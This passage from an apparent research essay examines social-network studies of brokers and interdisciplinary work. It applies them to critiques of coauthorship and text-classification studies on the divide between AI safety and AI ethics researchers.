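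People remain brokers for longer than their individual bridging ties last, apparently by continually replacing the ties they lose. Kleinbaum found in 2018 that people who had held brokerage positions in the past were the most likely to hold them later. Sasovova and colleagues found that new structural holes around people far outnumbered those that had closed.

This is a problem for anyone who studies brokers through publications. A joint paper stays in the database forever, so a network built from ten years of papers will show many bridges that nobody has used for nine years.

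### Physicists and sociologists who connect their colleagues

Scientists are a closer comparison for AI researchers because they have no common boss in Burt's sense, and their peers decide which papers to publish and cite.

*Choosing Collaboration Partners* (Heiberger and Wieczorek, 2016) followed 250,000 physics papers from the day they were posted on a preprint server until a high-impact journal published them or the data ended. An advantage of this design is that it includes papers that failed to reach such a journal. Physicists with low constraint had a significantly better chance of publishing in one, even if they lacked well-connected coauthors. A moderate number of long-lasting collaborations also helped.

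In *Cumulative Advantage of Brokerage in Physics* (2026), Bachmann, Espín-Noboa and colleagues studied physicists who bring their coauthors together. They found that those who took part in brokerage early in their careers did more of it later. Successful scientists took part more and appeared to benefit more from it, so a small early lead could grow. It is hard to tell whether brokerage or success came first, since a successful physicist has more coauthors to introduce and more people who want to meet them.

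Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Academic match-makers in sociology*, applied a similar definition to people who had published in sociology. They defined a match-maker as someone who writes a paper with two earlier coauthors who have never written with each other. They found 80,923 match-makers, and nearly 30% of authors with more than 20 publications had made at least one such match.

Some match-making would happen by chance, because anyone who writes many papers with many people will sometimes be the link between two of them. To see how often, the team built a null model by shuffling authors among papers from the same year and field, while keeping the number of papers per author and of authors per paper unchanged. In the shuffled data, the share of match-makers among these productive authors stayed below 10%. Actual match-makers most often made their first match about ten years into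 their careers, compared with 25 years in the null model. Chance therefore explains only part of match-making, and match-making is not limited to old and eminent researchers.

The evidence that match-making benefits researchers is weaker. More than 40% of the match-makers' papers appeared in journals from the top quarter of their category, compared with 31.2% of all papers in the collection. But a match-maker's paper has at least three authors by definition, while the full collection includes single-author papers. Chen and colleagues also compared the match-makers' papers with others from the same year whose authors had similar experience, and the advantage remained. They do not mention team size when describing that comparison, so part of the advantage may come from having several authors.

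Chen and colleagues also asked what happened to match-makers afterwards. They counted a match-maker as "abandoned" if the two people she had introduced went on to write more papers without her than with her. By one measure nearly all match-makers were eventually abandoned, and by another about half were. It is also hard to compare these rates with chance, because the shuffled data show almost no abandonment in one analysis and more than the real data in another. The first paper without the match-maker typically came about two years after the introduction. Chen and colleagues interpret abandonment as normal for projects that need different people at different times, but publication records can't show whether a match-maker left on good terms or was excluded.

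These match-makers usually work within or near a discipline. They often introduce a regular collaborator to a relative newcomer, which looks like an experienced researcher bringing in a junior one. If Maya introduced Wei to a new doctoral student in AI safety, she would count as a match-maker, provided she had already published with both. Introducing Wei to Ines would count in the same way but would take much more effort from everyone involved.

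*Communities, Knowledge Creation, and Information Diffusion* (Lambiotte and Panzarasa, 2009) describes a study by Panzarasa and Opsahl that did take account of what people knew. It examined the scholars whose publications British universities had submitted to the 2001 national research assessment in business and management. Scholars who connected two otherwise separate collaborators did better if those collaborators had different kinds of knowledge. Where everyone's knowledge was much the same, the highly cited scholars tended to have collaborators who already worked with one another. This is encouraging for Maya, whose contacts in the two fields know very different things, although nobody has suggested that the British management scholars were divided by similar hostility.

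### Working across disciplines

A scientist can connect people without mixing disciplines, and the results for mixing are less favourable. Heiberger and Wieczorek found that low constraint helped physicists, but that collaborating across disciplines, or across the subfields of physics, made publication in specialized journals less likely for physicists in almost every kind of network position. They had expected such collaborations to improve a paper's chances.

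Erin Leahey, Christine Beckman and Taryn Stanko examined the drawbacks and benefits of interdisciplinary research in *Prominent but Less Productive* (2017), using about 32,000 articles by almost 900 scientists at American research centres. Their measure of interdisciplinary work gave more weight to combinations of distant disciplines. Scientists who did more of this work published fewer papers but received more citations. Leahey and her colleagues suggest that output may be lower because learning another discipline and working with its members takes time, and because reviewers may put up more obstacles.

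These reasons have different consequences for a bridging researcher. A patient employer can make allowance for slow work, but patience will not help much if reviewers resist it. In either case, a young researcher notices the missing papers before the citations arrive, and a hiring committee in her fourth year may see only the missing papers.

Grant decisions are a more direct test of how specialists receive such work. In *Interdisciplinary Research Has Consistently Lower Funding Success* (2016), Lindell Bromham, Russell Dinnage and Xia Hua analysed 18,476 proposals, both funded and rejected, submitted to the Australian Research Council's Discovery programme over five years. Applicants had to label each proposal with field-of-research codes. The team arranged these codes in a tree, as biologists do with species, so that a proposal joining two branches of physics counted as less interdisciplinary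 than one joining physics and history. The more interdisciplinary a proposal was, the less likely it was to be funded, even after the team accounted for the main field, the number of collaborators and the type of institution.

The Australian study can't establish whether reviewers were biased or the proposals were weaker. Someone who works in two disciplines may well make mistakes in one of them. But the study shows that sharing a funder is different from sharing a boss, because a funder may want interdisciplinary research and still rely on specialists to choose which proposals to fund.

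These studies suggest that mixed work does worse where specialists decide what to accept, and better where anyone who finds it useful can cite it. If the same is true in AI, a researcher who works in both safety and ethics could be cited often but struggle to publish in either field's main venues, so citations alone would overstate her standing.

### Where brokers pay

The scientists in these studies mostly faced indifference or puzzlement. In *When Brokers May Not Work* (2007), Zhixing Xiao and Anne Tsui studied four Chinese high-tech companies, a setting with strong expectations of loyalty. They related the structural holes in each employee's network to salary and bonus. Employees with more structural holes tended to earn less, after Xiao and Tsui allowed for other influences on pay. The loss was greater in companies with a clan-like culture, in which members expected commitment to one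 another and to the firm.

Xiao and Tsui argue that people in high-commitment firms are expected to share what they know. An employee who profits from being the only link between two colleagues violates that expectation, and they may stop telling her things. Employees who brought their contacts together did better in these firms, so colleagues apparently objected to keeping people apart rather than to knowing people in different groups. Maya would therefore do well to introduce Wei and Ines to each other.

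Loyalty within the company is a more plausible explanation than national culture, which does not account for the result by itself. Kwon and colleagues call the findings on culture mixed and cite work by Burt and Katarzyna Burzynska in which Chinese managers did benefit from brokerage. The four companies also had bosses who could reward work across groups, as the American one did, yet brokers still lost money. A common boss helps brokers only if the boss and the colleagues the boss hears from approve of what brokers do.

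Brokers fare worse when groups are openly hostile to each other. Kwon and colleagues cite Barnes and colleagues (2016) as evidence that brokerage hurts the broker in a badly fragmented organization where people think in terms of "us" and "them". They also mention research in which brokers who fitted in culturally with their colleagues succeeded more often. A researcher who writes and argues like an insider in each field may therefore escape some of the suspicion, but few people can do that in two fields with such different habits.

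In politics, the two sides are hostile and nobody is in charge of both. Kiran Garimella, Gianmarco De Francisci Morales and colleagues studied Twitter users in *Political Discourse on Social Media* (2018). They gave each user one score for the political leaning of the content the user shared, and another for the leaning of the content the user received from accounts they followed. Most users saw largely what they agreed with, but some shared material from both the left and the right. The researchers compared these bipartisan users with partisans.

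Bipartisan users were less central than partisan users, meaning roughly that they were less prominent in the network of who follows whom. They also received less appreciation, measured by retweets and likes. The team called this difference the "price of bipartisanship".

This is not necessarily punishment. People may follow an account because they know what they will get from it, and an account that posts from both sides often disappoints readers on each side. Bipartisan users may also care less about politics, or post duller things. Likes also differ from peer review, since a like takes no effort and a reviewer is supposed to read the paper. But Maya's position is similar in one important way, because each audience sees what she says to the other and no editor or employer rewards her for reaching both.

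### Position or ability

Most of these studies cannot separate the effect of a broker's position from the effect of the qualities that help people reach it. Someone clever, energetic and sociable will probably get to know people in several groups. She will probably also have good ideas and earn promotions, and might have done so even if she had stayed in one group.

Burt could partly address this for 114 of his managers, using their grades from the company's leadership programme as a rough measure of ability. Managers with open networks had better grades, but when he entered both grades and constraint in the same analysis, only constraint predicted the rating of a manager's idea. This test used only one measure of ability and covered about a sixth of the managers. He also measured networks before the promotions he was predicting, so those promotions could not have created the networks. Talent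 remains a possible explanation, since it would also have been there before the survey.

Research on who becomes a broker partly supports the sceptic. According to Kwon and colleagues, "chameleon-like" people, who adapt their behaviour to different company, are more likely to become brokers. Across many studies, however, personality had only a fairly small effect. Status may matter more, because prominent people attract contacts who don't know one another.

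Money can also make institutions into brokers. *Funding shapes the anatomy of scientific research* (2015) reports that the universities with the most funding held brokerage positions in a network of funded partnerships. Their position may have helped them win grants, but a rich university also attracts partners that have no connection with each other.

Chen and colleagues suggest that match-making resembles an inherent trait that appears early in a career. If they are right, the trait may help explain publication in better journals, along with the introduction itself. Their null model cannot separate the two effects, because it can only show that match-making is more common than expected by chance.

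Another weakness of studies of working scientists is that they tend to leave out people who fail. The figure of nearly 30% applies to authors with more than 20 publications, so it excludes a student who tried to join two fields, pleased neither and left research after three papers. The gains from brokerage may therefore look larger than they are for somebody deciding whether to try it.

The studies that find brokering harmful have the same problem in reverse. Twitter users who share from both sides, and scientists who apply for grants across disciplines, may differ from their peers in ways that would have held them back anyway. Following the same people before and after they start to bridge groups would be an improvement, and an experiment would be better still. An experiment should be possible, since Kwon and colleagues cite research by Burt and Don Ronchi on teaching people to network more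 strategically. But nobody is likely to randomly assign young AI researchers to work in both fields.

### The closest comparison

Burt's company is the best-known case but a poor match for AI safety and AI ethics. Its units neglected each other but didn't object to each other's work, and they had the same management. Physics and sociology are closer because peers judge the work, but most of the brokers there connected people who would read each other's papers without much resentment. Specialists from different disciplines judged the Australian grant applicants, who did worse even without hostility between the disciplines. The two sides on Twitter had no common management and were hostile to each other, unlike the groups in the scientific cases. But researchers have to worry about jobs, grants and reviewers as well as an audience.

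The case of AI safety and AI ethics probably falls somewhere between those of the grant applicants and the Twitter users. If so, a researcher who openly works in both fields can be expected to publish fewer papers than an equally able specialist and have more trouble in each field's core venues, though her best work may attract citations from well outside them. These disadvantages should be larger when the two fields are quarrelling in public, and smaller if she is a gatekeeper who belongs securely to one field and only borrows methods from the other. Any large rewards should come mainly from an employer or funder that decides whom to support itself instead of leaving the decision to specialists.

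## Coauthorship data on AI safety and AI ethics

Evidence about managers, physicists and Twitter users applies only indirectly to AI researchers. The main evidence on AI safety and AI ethics is the coauthorship network that Roytburg and Miller posted in December 2025 and published in July 2026. They conclude that the two fields are largely separate and that the connection between them depends on a few brokers. A check of their figures supports the first conclusion, though the fields are less separate than they appear. The second conclusion mostly fails, because paths between the fields depend almost as heavily on a few people when each author's field is assigned at random.

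### From 102,329 papers to 4,564 authors

Roytburg and Miller started with 102,329 papers from 2020 to 2025, drawn from twelve venues: four general machine-learning conferences, five venues for research on language, and three specialist conferences (FAccT, AIES and one on secure and trustworthy machine learning). They left out preprints, partly because they have not passed peer review and partly because the same work often appears again at a conference.

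Roytburg and Miller searched for papers using 114 safety keywords, such as "reward hacking" and "existential risk", and 102 ethics keywords, such as "algorithmic bias" and "facial recognition". They kept the 11,831 papers that matched at least one keyword. The preprint's appendix reports a test of the keywords on 225 papers that they had labelled by hand. The keywords matched 91% of the safety papers and 80% of the ethics papers, but the false-positive rates were high, at 41% for safety and 56% for ethics.

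They therefore used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to check from each title and abstract that the paper's main topic was AI safety or AI ethics. That left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. Two people reviewed 120 of the model's decisions; one agreed with 109 and the other with 113. But the model kept 98% of the keyword matches from ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, and only 53% of those from NeurIPS, which publishes similar work. This may not matter much, because the papers that passed both filters made up a similar share of each conference, 5.7% of ICLR and 6.7% of NeurIPS.

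Next they scored each paper by dividing its number of safety matches by its total number of matches. A paper with three safety keywords and one ethics keyword scores 0.75. They classified papers scoring 1 as pure safety, papers scoring 0 as pure ethics, and papers in between as mixed. They then combined the scores of each author's papers and classified the authors in the same way.

| | Pure safety | Pure ethics | Mixed | Total |
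|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | 2,874 | 2,959 | 609 | 6,442 |
| All authors | 9,634 | 7,264 | 3,792 | 20,690 |
| Authors with two or more papers | 1,233 | 1,003 | 2,328 | 4,564 |

The network contains only the 4,564 authors with at least two papers. Two authors have a tie if they have written a paper together.

Any large network has clusters and a few very well-connected people, so Roytburg and Miller compared theirs with two null models. One keeps every tie in place and assigns the field labels at random. The other keeps each author's number of ties but randomizes who is connected to whom. They ran each model about a thousand times and checked how often the result matched the figure from the real network.

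Roytburg and Miller found that 83.1% of coauthorship ties joined authors in the same field. The best-connected 1% of authors, about 46 people, lay on 58.0% of the shortest routes between safety and ethics authors, and the best-connected 5% lay on 88.1%. The abstract attributes a similar figure to 5% of papers, but the table behind it counts authors. Chains of at most five coauthorships connected 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs, compared with 21.5% when the field labels were shuffled. When they removed 100 of the best-connected authors, the top 1%'s share of routes fell to zero. They concluded that exchange between the fields was "critically dependent on a few central individuals".

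### How an author becomes mixed

More than half of the authors in the network are mixed. An author can count as mixed without being interested in both fields, so this share doesn't show how many researchers bridge them.

The safety list includes "interpretability" and "explainability", as well as "testing" and "validation", which are common words in machine-learning abstracts. The ethics list includes "hate speech", "misinformation" and "copyright". Suppose a researcher writes an abstract about a program that detects hate speech and mentions the program's "interpretability". Both she and her paper would count as mixed, even though she has not connected the two fields' agendas and may not know they are separate. "Transparency" is on the ethics list and "AI transparency" is on the safety list, so a simple text search would count the longer phrase once for each field.

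The language model does not solve this problem, because it only removes papers on unrelated topics. The keywords still sort the remaining papers into safety and ethics, so a stray match that was harmless at the first step can change an author's label at the next.

Some mixed papers do combine AI safety and AI ethics. Hadfield-Menell's argument for including neglected people does too, and it would count as mixed if its abstract used the right words. Such work seems to be rare. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh had a language model assess the full texts of a different collection and classed 59 of 3,555 papers (1.7%) as critical bridging, compared with the 9.5% that are mixed here.

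An author can also become mixed by writing one pure safety paper and one pure ethics paper. This is more promising, but it depends on what the two labels cover. FAccT and AIES together supplied 1,349 of the 6,442 papers. Even if all of those were pure ethics papers, more than half of the 2,959 pure ethics papers must have come from other venues, mostly general conferences on machine learning and language. Many of these are presumably technical papers, such as a method for removing gender bias from a language model. A typical mixed author may well be a machine-learning researcher who published a method against bias one year and a method for more robust classifiers the next. Colleagues at the same conferences would see this as ordinary work on two topics within machine learning.

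The safety label is even broader. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) argues that AI safety neglects racial harm. To test this, Silva classified papers from ten conferences using a narrower definition of safety, which covers work on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against misuse, loss of control or catastrophe. Robustness and explanation for narrow systems form a separate category. Of the 4,317 papers matched with the earlier study, 81.1% of those labelled ethics kept their label, but only 27.3% of those labelled safety did.

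Silva also used a language model, so the result compares two definitions and doesn't count mistakes. Silva describes the earlier labels as a language model's, whereas Roytburg and Miller describe scores based on keywords, and it is unclear how often the two methods would produce different labels. Still, on the narrower definition, most of the papers on the safety side have little to do with the risks that people in AI ethics call a distraction. A coauthorship between a robustness researcher and a fairness researcher links the two sides of the network, but the two researchers may not belong to groups that are hostile to each other.

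Authors with more papers are also more likely to count as mixed. Suppose a safety researcher has no interest in ethics, but each of her papers has a 9.5% chance of counting as mixed, the average for the collection. She would have an 18% chance of being a mixed author after two papers and about a 50% chance after seven. Of the 16,126 authors with a single paper, whom the network excludes, 9% were mixed, compared with 51% of those with two or more. Some of that difference must come from people who really did move between topics, but a long publication list will eventually contain both kinds of keyword.

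Even so, the 51% figure is some evidence of separation. If authors had drawn their papers at random from the whole collection, about 59% of those with exactly two papers would be mixed, and about 81% of those with three. The real share is lower, even though it includes everyone with more than two papers and everyone with a stray keyword. Authors tend to stay on one side. Most researchers in most subjects write their second paper on something close to their first, so this is evidence of specialization but not necessarily of conflict between the fields.

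### The figure of 83.1%

Roytburg and Miller report that 73.5% of ties involving safety researchers stay within safety and 68.2% of ties involving ethics researchers stay within ethics. Homophily across the whole network is 83.1%, which looks odd at first because it is higher than either figure.

The overall share of internal ties is higher than either field's because a cross-field tie lowers both fields' shares but counts only once in the total. If there were 100 cross-field ties, there would have to be about 277 ties within safety for 73.5% of the safety ties to be internal, because 277 is 73.5% of 377. By the same reasoning, there would be about 214 ties within ethics. That makes 491 internal ties out of 591, or 83.1%.

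The sum matches the overall figure without treating mixed authors as a separate group. If they were one, the total would also have to include their ties to safety authors, to ethics authors and to one another. The match is not a coincidence, because the same calculation reproduces all ten of the study's overall homophily figures to within a tenth of a percentage point. The count therefore uses only two groups, although the network has three kinds of author.

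Under Roytburg and Miller's definitions, a pure safety author and a pure ethics author can never have a tie. Suppose Wei is pure safety and Ines is pure ethics, and they write a paper together. The paper must match at least one keyword. If it matches a safety keyword, Ines is no longer pure ethics, and if it matches an ethics keyword, Wei is no longer pure safety. Roytburg and Miller may have dropped every tie to a mixed author, and with those ties 51% of the people in the network, but homophily would then be 100%.

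More likely, they assigned each mixed author to the field that supplied most of her keywords, though they don't explain their method. If so, the 83.1% describes how often people who lean towards a field write with others who lean the same way, rather than collaboration between authors they call "exclusively focused on either safety or ethics".

Either way, the figure needs a baseline, since two groups of similar size would have many ties within the same group even if coauthors were paired at random. With 1,233 safety authors and 1,003 ethics authors, random mixing would put about 50.5% of ties within a field. If mixed authors are assigned to one field or the other, the group sizes are unknown, but the ties imply a baseline of 50.6%. About 17% of coauthorship ties in the real network cross fields, roughly a third of the 49% or so expected under random mixing.

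This is the strongest result in the study, but it is partly an effect of how authors are labelled, because a joint paper both creates a tie between two authors and helps decide each one's label. In a hypothetical field without communities, everyone writes three papers, a coin toss decides whether each paper is about safety or ethics, and each author gets the label that fits most of their papers. Two people who wrote one of their three papers together would have the same label 62.5% of the time, and two who wrote two together would match 75% of the time. An observer who expected 50% would see a divide, even though the topics were random.

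Neither null model corrects for this, because both keep the authors' final labels and break the connection between those labels and the papers that produced them. A better test would shuffle the papers' labels and then recalculate the authors' labels from them. Without that test, nobody can tell how much of the rise from 50.6% to 83.1% is due to researchers' choice of colleagues. Some of it probably is, because 83.1% is well above even the second coin-toss figure, and few coauthors share two thirds of their papers.

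It is also unclear whether 83.1% is unusual. People mostly write with colleagues from their own laboratory, and a laboratory tends to specialize. The same figure for two related fields on good terms, such as computer vision and language processing, would be a useful comparison, but Roytburg and Miller do not give one. In *Closing the Gap*, an essay on the two fields' funding, Leclerc compares 83.1% with a study of Brazilian research in which 64.8% of collaborations stayed within a discipline, though he warns that the two numbers are not directly comparable. The Brazilian disciplines may in fact be more separate than AI safety and AI ethics. With eight disciplines of equal size, random mixing would keep only 12.5% of collaborations within a discipline, so 64.8% would be much further above chance than 83.1% is with two groups.

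Roytburg and Miller also built a network of papers, in which two papers have a tie if they share an author. Its homophily is lower, at 71.2%, and they infer that a few bridging authors make the literature look more integrated than the people who write it. That may be true, but one prolific author can greatly affect such a network. Someone with ten safety papers and ten ethics papers creates 100 cross-field ties. The lower figure could therefore reflect a few dedicated bridging researchers or a few heads of large laboratories who put their names on all their labs' papers.

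### Distance between the fields

The preprint by Roytburg and Miller includes a table, missing from the published version, of how many pairs of authors are within three, five and seven hops of each other.

| Pairs of authors | Three hops | Five hops | Seven hops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety–safety | 4.1% | 23.6% | 40.0% |
| Ethics–ethics | 2.3% | 15.0% | 29.5% |
| Safety–ethics | 1.8% | 16.9% | 33.8% |

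At five hops, a safety author and an ethics author are slightly more likely to be connected (16.9%) than two ethics authors are (15.0%). The difference is larger at seven hops. The 16.9% figure is therefore not good evidence of a schism between safety and ethics, because the same reasoning would imply a deeper schism within ethics.

These figures mainly reflect that safety authors are better connected in general. An ethics author may belong to a small team that writes with nobody else, so she can reach neither field. Safety authors are more often part of a large connected group, so an ethics author with a route to one of them has a fairly short route to many. Roytburg and Miller compare the cross-field figure with the average of the two fields, which hides this difference in connectedness. By that comparison, cross-field pairs are 2.4 percentage points behind at five hops and 1.0 behind at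 seven, where the difference is no longer statistically significant.

The published version compares 16.9% with the 21.5% expected from shuffled labels, which makes the gap look larger. Shuffling changes the labels but not the coauthorship ties, so if it covered all 4,564 authors, 21.5% is roughly the share of all pairs that can reach each other within five hops, regardless of field. Those pairs include mixed authors, who tend to have more papers and therefore more coauthors. Same-field pairs also fall below 21.5%, averaging 19.3%. Nearly half of the 4.6-point gap is therefore a difference between mixed authors and everyone else, and only the rest has to do with the two fields.

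The gap at three hops is more interesting because people are more likely to know a colleague's colleague than someone five steps away. At three hops, cross-field pairs are the least connected of all, at 1.8%. Again, part of this follows from the definitions. Two safety authors can be one hop apart, but a pure safety author and a pure ethics author must be at least two apart, since any paper they wrote together would make at least one of them mixed. For the same reason, every route between them passes through a mixed author. This is true of any network labelled in this way, so it doesn't prove that mixed authors are brokers.

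Roytburg and Miller also measured distance in a way that places frequent coauthors closer together, so that two people with four joint papers are a quarter as far apart as two with one. Average distances were similar within and between fields. Across the full distribution, cross-field pairs were somewhat further apart. The difference was statistically significant, though with so many pairs even a small difference can be. They call it "friction", which fairly describes its size.

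The coauthorship network has a gap between the two fields, mainly at close range. A safety researcher is less likely to have a coauthor, or a coauthor's coauthor, in ethics than in safety. At longer distances, both fields are part of the same loosely connected network of AI research, much of which no researcher in either field can reach through coauthors. Even within seven coauthorship links, 60% of pairs of safety researchers are not connected.

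### Brokers or hubs

The claim about brokers is based on the shortest routes between the fields. The table gives the share of these routes that pass through the best-connected authors, first in the whole network and then after Roytburg and Miller removed the authors with the most ties.

| Authors removed | Top 1%: real | Top 1%: labels shuffled | Top 1%: ties rewired | Top 5%: real | Top 5%: labels shuffled | Top 5%: ties rewired |
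|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 58.0% | 52.9% | 38.3% | 88.1% | 86.4% | 77.0% |
| 50 | 13.2% | 14.1% | 3.6% | 84.9% | 82.5% | 63.4% |
| 100 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 81.8% | 77.5% | 44.2% |
| 200 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 50.8% | 47.5% | 18.3% |

The division between safety and ethics accounts for only about five points of the 58.0%, because the same 1% of authors still lie on 52.9% of the routes when the field labels are assigned at random. Another 38 points would be there in a network where authors had the same number of ties but random partners. The remaining 15 or so come from the way real coauthors cluster in teams. For the top 5% of authors, the division between the fields contributes less than two points.

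The five-point difference is still more than chance would explain, according to the study's own test, so the best-connected authors do seem to matter slightly more for routes between safety and ethics than for routes in general. But this isn't enough to call them brokers between the fields, because most long routes in the network run through well-connected people.

The fall to 0.0% is less dramatic than it sounds. The top 1% consists of about 46 authors, and Roytburg and Miller seem to have used a fixed list of them. If so, removing the 100 authors with the most ties removed everyone on the list, and no routes could then pass through them. The same zero appears in both null models, including the one with meaningless labels, so it is not specific to AI safety and AI ethics.

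This result is easy to misread. The table gives the share of routes that use certain people, not how many pairs would still have a route without them. Leclerc confuses the two when he writes that connectivity between the two communities "drops to zero" once the top 1% of bridge authors are gone, and that the communities are then completely disconnected. If Maya gave up research, no routes would run through her, but Wei could still reach Ines if Tomas and Kofi, or anyone else linking them, had written together.

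Roytburg and Miller encourage the mistake by writing that overall connectivity plummets, and much faster than in the null models. Their figures for the top 5% contradict the second claim, since removing 200 authors lowers the share least in the real network. It falls from 88.1% to 50.8% there, from 86.4% to 47.5% with shuffled labels, and from 77.0% to 18.3% with rewired ties.

Another problem is that they chose which authors to remove by number of ties, which identifies hubs rather than brokers. This ranking would put Maya level with Ruth, who connects nobody, and both far below the head of a large laboratory who has never written with anyone outside it. A test of whether brokers hold the fields together would remove the authors with the highest betweenness between safety and ethics, then count how many pairs lost their connection.

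Big teams make the confusion worse. A paper with 40 authors creates 780 ties if all of them are in the network, because every pair of authors is tied. That is as many ties as 260 papers with three authors each would add. Somebody who ran one experiment for the large paper gains 39 new coauthors, more than Maya would gain by writing 19 papers with two new people each time. If the abstract mentions both "red teaming", a safety keyword, and "social bias", an ethics keyword, all 40 become mixed authors. A common remedy is to give each tie less weight when the team is larger, but in this study the weight of a tie depends on how many papers two people have written together.

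One result of the removal test supports the idea that well-connected people bridge the two fields. Removing the 100 authors with the most ties raises homophily from 83.1% to 85.8%, and removing the top 400 raises it to 90.7%, which means cross-field ties fall from about 17% of the total to about 9%. The people with the most coauthors therefore have more than their share of coauthors from the other field. They may be building bridges deliberately, or they may have so many coauthors and papers that some were bound to be in the other field. Counting ties can't show which explanation is right, but reading a few dozen authors' papers might.

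### What happened to these authors

Roytburg and Miller do not name any of the people they call brokers. They also do not report how many of the best-connected authors are mixed, what those authors work on or who employs them. They did not set out to measure careers, and their data contain no citations, appointments, grants or rejections. Even if the top 46 were celebrated professors, they might have become famous before they became well connected.

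The network is also poorly suited to finding researchers who lost standing. It excludes anyone with only one paper in the collection, because including them would make the network too sparse to analyse. That leaves out 1,464 authors whose only paper there was mixed. Most of them probably used a stray keyword or published their other work elsewhere. Some may have tried to bridge the fields and given up, but the study provides no way to identify them.

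The choice of venues also leaves out much AI safety research, which often appears as preprints or on websites. A researcher who publishes her ethics work at FAccT and her safety work on the Alignment Forum would appear in this network as purely an ethics author. A philosopher who writes about both fields in journals, usually alone, would not appear at all, and a conference paper would give her no ties if she were its only author. The people whose work most openly addresses the divide may therefore be among those the network is most likely to miss or misclassify.

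The study also doesn't show how collaboration between the fields changed over time. It combines six years of papers into one network, and the only yearly figures it reports are the numbers of papers. If ties between safety and ethics are as short-lived as those of Burt's bankers, many of the bridges in the network are no longer active. Nearly half of the papers date from 2024 and 2025, after the public quarrels of 2023, and separate figures for the years before and after the quarrels would show whether cross-field collaboration declined.

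Nobody appears to have repeated the network analysis. Silva checked the labels but not the ties, and cites the study for its account of who is separated from whom. The published version links to code and data, so a modest follow-up should be feasible. Researchers could start with the mixed authors with the highest betweenness between the fields, ask readers from both fields to judge whether those authors' papers really join the two agendas, and then compare their later jobs and citations with those of specialists who started in the same year with similar records. They should also try to trace the 1,464 authors with one mixed paper, since anyone whose career suffered badly from bridging the fields is more likely to be in that group than among the best-connected 1%.

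## What papers in each field say about the other

Co-authorship doesn't show what researchers think of each other's fields, so Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh looked for evidence in the texts of papers. For the October 2026 revision of their study, they used a language model to classify how each of 3,555 papers dealt with the other field. The model classified 95.4% of them as containing neither discussion of the other field in any depth nor any attempt to join its concerns to the paper's own.

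### Two scales and four modes

The ethics half of the collection has 1,775 papers from the proceedings of FAccT and AIES since 2018. AI safety has no such conferences, so Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh assembled the other 1,780 papers by extending an earlier collection with work from about 35 laboratories and institutes and some individual researchers. The organizations include Anthropic, OpenAI, the policy institute RAND and the UK AI Security Institute. They left out blog posts.

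The judge, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, scored each paper from one to four on two scales. The engagement scale measures how directly a paper discusses the other field's positions or the tension between the fields. A paper scores one if it never mentions the other field and two if it cites it in passing. To score three or four, it must make the other field a major thread or its central topic. The integration scale measures how far a paper brings the two fields' concerns together. A paper that combines a fairness metric with a robustness technique scores only two if it treats both as just technical components. A three requires an explicit argument that the fields' concerns are connected, and a four requires a joint framework, method or proposal that serves both.

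High and low scores on the two scales give four modes.

| Mode | Engagement | Integration | Safety papers | Ethics papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Low | Low | about 1,690 | about 1,700 |
| Compartmentalized coexistence | Low | High | 48 | 24 |
| Radical confrontation | High | Low | 6 | 26 |
| Critical bridging | High | High | 38 | 21 |

(The split of the 72 coexistence papers follows from other percentages in the study.)

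Some of these names are misleading. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define disengagement as a deliberate refusal to discuss the tension between the fields, often in the name of neutrality, but the model could only detect whether a paper discussed the tension. Someone who leaves AI ethics out of a paper on a faster way to detect outliers isn't refusing to discuss it. The 95.4% is therefore a poor measure of hostility or avoidance. Comparing it with the same figure for two neighbouring fields that get along would make it more informative, but nobody seems to have calculated one.

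The label "coexistence" probably doesn't fit these 72 papers well. It is defined as each side pursuing its own agenda and leaving the other alone, but the papers scored high on integration, and a paper that acknowledges the other field's concerns but keeps them separate should score low. If "high" means three or four, as seems likely, the 72 papers connect the two fields' concerns without arguing about the fields' differences. A reader who cares more about joint work than about debate could reasonably add them to the 59 bridging papers, for a total of 131, or 3.7% of the collection.

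### How far to trust the judge

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh compared the model's scores with human scores on 272 papers. They report agreement as Cohen's kappa, which is zero when two judges agree only as often as they would by chance and one when they always agree. Kappa was at first a mediocre 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration. It rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after they reviewed the disputed papers with the model's written reasons in front of them.

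The lower figures are a better guide than the higher ones to how often an independent reader would have given the same score, because a person who has just read a fluent explanation for a score is more likely to accept it, even if it is wrong. The lower figures are lowest for integration, which separates bridging from confrontation.

Errors also matter more when the thing being counted is rare. If the model had missed bridging in just 1% of the papers it classified as disengaged, there would be 34 more bridging papers, an increase of more than half. Bridging would still be rare after any plausible correction, but the exact count of 59 is not very reliable.

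### Who confronts and who bridges

The model classed 2.14% of safety papers and 1.19% of ethics papers as bridging. For confrontation, the figures were 0.34% and 1.48%.

About as many safety papers (44) as ethics papers (47) discuss the other field in depth, counting both bridging and confrontation. More than half of those 47 ethics papers are confrontational, compared with about one in seven of those 44 safety papers. This fits Häggström's impression that the calls for the other side to be quiet come mostly from AI ethics.

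Some of the difference may be due to the instructions that Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh gave the model. It had to give a low integration score to any paper that takes up the other field's concerns but dismisses its approach, however much the paper discusses both fields. An ethics paper arguing that loss of control is a real danger, but that safety researchers are tackling it the wrong way, could therefore count as confrontational. Safety researchers may also criticize ethics research mostly on forums and social media, which the collection leaves out. And Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh assigned each paper to a field based on where they found it, so a friendly paper that a safety researcher publishes at AIES counts as an ethics paper.

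Even the confrontational papers are fairly mild compared with the public quarrel. A further analysis used the model to record the positions that the 163 papers outside the disengaged group took on particular risks and remedies. In 71% of 1,254 cases, the paper endorsed the risk as real or the remedy as useful. It gave qualified support in 26% and rejected the risk or remedy in only 1.4%, or about 17 cases. Reviewers and editors presumably remove much of the anger, and most papers spend more pages on their own argument than on an opponent's. A researcher who reads only the literature might therefore think the two fields are on better terms than they are.

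The two groups also cover similar topics. The possibility of catastrophe, and how people ought to talk about it, comes up in 44% of both bridging and confrontational papers, but in only 21% of coexistence papers. In *From Coded Bias to Existential Threat*, for example, Hendrik Schopmans notes that the experts who most stress AI's inevitability stand to gain from government support for it. For 14 of the 15 themes the model identified, the share of papers did not differ significantly between any two of the three groups. With so few papers, only large differences would have been significant, and nobody checked the model's coding of the themes. Still, researchers who attack the other field seem to have read much the same things as those who want to work with it.

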